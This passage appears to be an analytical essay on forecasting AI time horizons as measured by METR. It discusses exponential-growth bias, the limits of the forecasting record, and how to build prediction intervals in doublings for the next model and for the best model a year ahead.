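A popular explanation for low forecasts is exponential-growth bias, the tendency to extend fast growth as if it were closer to a straight line. Someone who sees 1, 2, 4, 8 and keeps adding 4 will reach 48 after ten more steps, while continued doubling gives 8,192. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a fast-growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. In some versions, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help.

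The bias explains little of the record above. In the experiments, people could read the growth rate from the data but failed to compound it. Many of AI Digest's respondents did compound, but at too low a rate. They multiplied an outdated revenue figure by two or three, while actual revenue grew 4.8 times during the year.

Forecasts calculated from formulas, without human intuition, have also been too low. METR's seven-month trend is an exact exponential, and after 14 months it was too low by a factor of four. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's influential 2020 forecasting model and a later one by Davidson. In both models, effective compute grew exponentially, but the growth rate was set too low.

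People's forecasts were too high for both SWE-Bench Verified and carbon removal, so they did not always underestimate fast growth.

The forecasts from the institute's 2026 panel fit the bias better. A rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach 8 hours in September 2027. But the panel's median expert expected 8 hours in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, which is much more consistent with that pace. The experts may have failed to compound the growth, or they may have expected progress to slow. Asking the same people for the doubling time as well as the date would distinguish the two explanations.

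### How much the record can show

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge whether forecasters' probabilities are reliable. Many forecasts also share an outcome, which makes the record even smaller than it looks. Pimpale and colleagues, AI Digest's respondents and the *AI 2027* team all predicted higher scores on SWE-Bench Verified than the best model reached in 2025. These errors may not be independent, since whatever held that model back made all three forecasts wrong. Similarly, METR's trends and the forecasts by Greenblatt, Cotra and the expert panel all depend on the same few time horizons.

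The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Survey organisers pick questions whose answers are in doubt, so they choose benchmarks on which models are improving quickly and leave out those that have saturated or barely move. This makes forecasters look worse than they would on a random sample of benchmarks. The 2022 tournament included many slow-moving quantities, which made simple trend lines look better.

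A count of correct predictions can also mislead if nobody stated probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them itself. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Whether being fully right 48% of the time is a good record depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made, which the count doesn't show.

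Nearly all these forecasts are about the best result by any model by a certain date. If one company's release falls short, another's can still make the forecast come true, as when Gemini 3 Pro supplied the RE-Bench result in AI Digest's survey. A forecast for one particular model depends on that model alone, and hardly anyone has published such forecasts with stated ranges.

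## What range should a forecast for the next model give?

For a frontier model due in about three months, a reasonable forecast is a time horizon 1.6 times the current record, with an 80% prediction interval from slightly below the record to three times the record. For the best model in a year's time, the middle value is about seven times the record, and the 80% prediction interval is roughly 3 to 18 times. An 80% prediction interval should contain the future result with 80% probability.

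### When the choice of curve starts to matter

Suppose again that the best model's horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 hours in four months. The table shows linear and exponential extrapolations from the 2-hour model.

| Months ahead | Straight line | Exponential | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 h | 4 h | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4 h | 8 h | 1.0 |
| 12 | 5 h | 16 h | 1.7 |
| 24 | 8 h | 128 h | 4.0 |

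METR (2026) says its estimates are often off by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. Four months ahead, that error is more than twice the gap between the curves. The error and the gap are equal at eight months, and at two years the gap is four times the error. A forecaster can therefore use either curve for the next model but has to justify the choice for 2028.

Epoch AI tested eight curves on past data but measured their errors no further than 12 months ahead, so their accuracy at two years is untested.

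### A forecast in doublings

Over a few months, the forecast needs only a pace and a spread:

step = days until release / doubling time + change in residual

The step is the number of doublings between the current record and the new model. The forecaster can't know the change in the residual in advance, so they assume it averages zero and take its spread from past models. Suppose the model is due in 90 days, the doubling time is 131 days and the spread (one standard deviation) is 0.5 doublings. The middle of the forecast is 90/131, or about 0.7 doublings. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, so the 80% range is 0.7 ± 0.64, or about 0.05 to 1.3 doublings. The new model's horizon would then be about 1.03 to 2.5 times the current one.

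A multiple is safer than a number of hours, because the errors that ErnestScribbler examined in the human times mostly shift both models together.

In the earlier table of 13 record-setting steps, the actual differences from the trend had a standard deviation of 0.56, slightly more than 0.5. Using 0.56 gives a range of −0.03 to 1.40 doublings, or 0.98 to 2.6 times the current horizon.

That spread may be too wide for today's models. Four of the 13 steps took the horizon from 5 minutes to 22, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a small gain in ability can move the horizon a long way in that range. Without those four steps, the spread falls to 0.37 and the average step is a little larger, so the forecast range becomes 0.4 to 1.3 doublings. The lower end rises much more than the upper end changes.

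However, the 13 steps leave out the five releases that fell short of the record. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) adds a sixth, GPT-5.3-Codex, whose first published horizon was 1% below GPT-5.2's. Including all six lowers the middle of the forecast to about 0.4 doublings and raises the spread to about 0.7. The range becomes −0.4 to 1.3 doublings, or 0.7 to 2.4 times the current record. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting the next release or the next record.

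### Why thirteen steps are not enough

Statisticians have long known that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that 95% intervals from one common family of forecasting models contained only 71% to 87% of later results. One reason, according to Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), is that models often predict new data less accurately than they fit old data. That reason applies here because METR fitted its trend to many of the same models that the 0.56 comes from.

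Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much a short record should widen a forecast. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the constant and the size of the shocks, K, from m past changes, the error variance τ steps ahead is approximately

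K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated constant, and it grows faster as the forecast reaches further ahead. Since K is also an estimate, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which makes extreme results more likely than the normal distribution does. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from earlier data alone, and it described the errors well.

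With 13 past steps, these corrections widen an 80% range for the next step by about 10%. With only the latest five steps, they widen it by about 31%. Using only recent models may give a better estimate of the current pace, but it makes the spread harder to estimate.

### Adding the other uncertainties

The release date is usually uncertain too. If it could easily be a month earlier or later, that adds a spread of 30/131, or 0.23 doublings, but only if the developer keeps improving the model in the extra time.

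The pace could also change. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time if growth is a steady exponential, which adds a spread of only 0.06 doublings over 90 days. But that interval is for the past pace and doesn't account for later changes. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 66% chance to a doubling time between 3 and 5.5 months, 18% to a shorter one and 15% to a longer one. This is a spread of about 0.22 doublings over 90 days.

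The 0.56 already includes the usual measurement error, so only error beyond that widens the range. An interval as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, which spans 3.7 doublings instead of the usual two or so, adds a spread of about 0.8.

Each row of the next table keeps the allowances from the rows above it.

| Added to the forecast | 80% range in doublings | Multiple of the current horizon |
|---|---|---|
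| Spread of past steps | −0.03 to 1.40 | 0.98 to 2.6 |
| Only 13 past steps | −0.10 to 1.48 | 0.93 to 2.8 |
| Release date uncertain by a month | −0.15 to 1.53 | 0.90 to 2.9 |
| Possible change of pace | −0.20 to 1.57 | 0.87 to 3.0 |
| Measurement as uncertain as Opus 4.6's | −0.67 to 2.04 | 0.63 to 4.1 |

Uncertainty about the date and the pace widens the range very little because independent uncertainties add as squares. Spreads of 0.56 and 0.23 combine to √(0.56² + 0.23²) = 0.61, rather than their sum, 0.79. The residual accounts for most of the range unless the measurement is unusually poor.

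The fourth row starts from the roughly 40-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026 and gives a range of 35 to 120 hours, with a middle value of 64. This range may still be too narrow. If intervals for AI miss the actual result as often as the ones R-bloggers describes, a forecaster who wants 80% coverage should calculate something closer to a 95% interval.

### The true step and the published number

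A forecast of how much better the next model will really be should have a narrower range than a forecast of the figure METR will publish. The gap between the two ranges depends on how much of the observed spread of 0.56 doublings is measurement error. An uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling for each model. If the errors of successive models were independent, the difference between two models would have a standard error of 0.7 doublings, which is more than the observed spread. So successive models probably share much of their error. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.32 doublings, which leaves a spread of 0.46 doublings from real variation.

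Using 0.46 in the fourth row of the table gives a range of −0.08 to 1.45 doublings for the true step, or 0.95 to 2.7 times the current horizon. This is only slightly narrower than the range for the published number, because most of the uncertainty in a typical step is about the model itself. For a model measured as poorly as Opus 4.6, the range for the true step would be little more than half as wide as the one for the published number.

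METR can also revise a number after publishing it. A correction to its curve fitting lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, a change of 0.27 doublings. METR published the first Opus 4.6 figure 15 days after the model's release, took a month for Claude Mythos Preview, and skipped some models. A forecast of the published number therefore needs a deadline, a named version of the test and a rule for what happens if no figure appears.

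Once a developer has announced a model, its scores on other benchmarks can help forecast its time horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) forecast a 16-hour horizon for Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, using the relation between general capability scores and METR's horizons for 14 reasoning models. METR later measured 17.4 hours. The forecast was good, but extending the 131-day trend from Opus 4.6 would have given 16.6 hours, so this one result doesn't show that benchmark scores give a better forecast than the trend.

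### Leaving room for large jumps

A normal distribution gives large jumps too little probability because it doesn't separate ordinary improvements from the few releases that bring a new training method or combine the progress of several internal models. If one release in ten gains an extra doubling for such a reason, the chance that the next model at least quadruples the horizon rises from about 1% to nearly 4%. The upper end of the simplest 80% range, in the first row of the table, rises from 2.6 to about 3 times the current horizon.

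We can't tell from the past steps how common these jumps are. A kind of jump that occurs in one release out of 20 has about an even chance of not appearing in 13 releases. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large shocks in their 53 technologies, but many of their figures were yearly averages, which, unlike a single model's score, would smooth out a sudden change.

Stating the chance of a very large step separately is therefore better than stretching the 80% range to include one. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% range of 0.9 to 3 times the current horizon and a 5% chance of more than four times.

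### After one surprising model

One surprising model should change the estimated pace only a little. Suppose 12 record-setting models came out 90 days apart, all exactly on a trend that doubles every 131 days, and the thirteenth lands one doubling above it. That model gained 1.7 doublings in 90 days, so an estimate based only on that step would give a doubling time of 53 days. Fitting a line to all 13 models gives 125 days.

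If the horizon doubles every 125 days, it grows 7.6-fold over the following year, compared with 6.9-fold on the old trend. If it doubles every 53 days, it grows about 115-fold.

If the fourteenth model is two doublings above the old line, the fitted doubling time falls further, to 117 days. By then a forecaster has some reason to fit the recent models separately. After the first surprise, a line fitted to only the latest six models would have given a doubling time of 108 days. Such a line would show a real change sooner, but errors would also shift it more.

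A surprise can also change the starting point of the next forecast. With real variation of 0.46 and measurement error of 0.32, about two-thirds of a typical surprise is real. If a model's published horizon is one doubling higher than expected, the best guess is that the model is really about 0.7 doublings better. The next published step should then be about 0.4 doublings after 90 days instead of the usual 0.7. When a measurement is as uncertain as that of Opus 4.6, only about a fifth of the surprise is likely to be real.

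When METR published its first figure for Opus 4.6, *AGI Progress Journal* concluded that growth was accelerating. But the next model to set a record, Mythos Preview, improved by almost exactly as much as the 131-day trend predicted. Opus 4.6 therefore looks more like a one-time jump than the start of faster growth, although METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth has sped up somewhat. After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asking whether people who changed their forecasts were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

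### The best model in a year

A forecast of the best model on a fixed date doesn't depend on any single release date, and one developer's disappointing model affects it less because a rival may set the record. At a doubling time of 131 days, the middle forecast for a year ahead is 2.8 doublings, or 6.9 times the current horizon. But the effect of uncertainty about the pace grows in proportion to time, so Manifold's spread rises from 0.22 doublings over 90 days to 0.9 over a year.

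The range also depends on whether surprises carry over from one model to the next. If models keep returning to the same trend line, the residual adds no more uncertainty to a one-year forecast than to a three-month forecast. If each model builds on the last, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, real surprises accumulate and the range widens with time. The table assumes five records a year and starts from a 40-hour horizon.

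| Surprises | 80% range in doublings | Multiple of the current horizon | Horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade | 1.4 to 4.1 | 2.7 to 18 | 110 to 710 hours |
| Accumulate | 1.0 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 24 | 80 to 960 hours |

Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk predicted technology costs better on average than a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. Their fitted relation implies a spread of about 2.1 doublings a year for something that doubles every 131 days, which would make the range wider than in either row. But this extrapolates far beyond their data, where the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved less than half as fast.

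The next table shows how much a change of pace matters at each distance. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year by early 2026, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. The last row assumes that the whole frontier doubles its pace, as METR found at Anthropic.

| Pace | Growth in 90 days | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before 2024 | 1.3 times | 3 times |
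| Doubling every 131 days | 1.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Pace in early 2026 | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Twice the 131-day pace | 2.6 times | 48 times |

All four results for 90 days fall inside the range for the next model, so the next-model forecast hardly depends on which pace is right. The 48-fold growth in the last row is far above both one-year ranges. A forecaster who sees at least a one-in-ten chance that the whole frontier doubles its pace would need to raise the upper end of the one-year range well above 24-fold.
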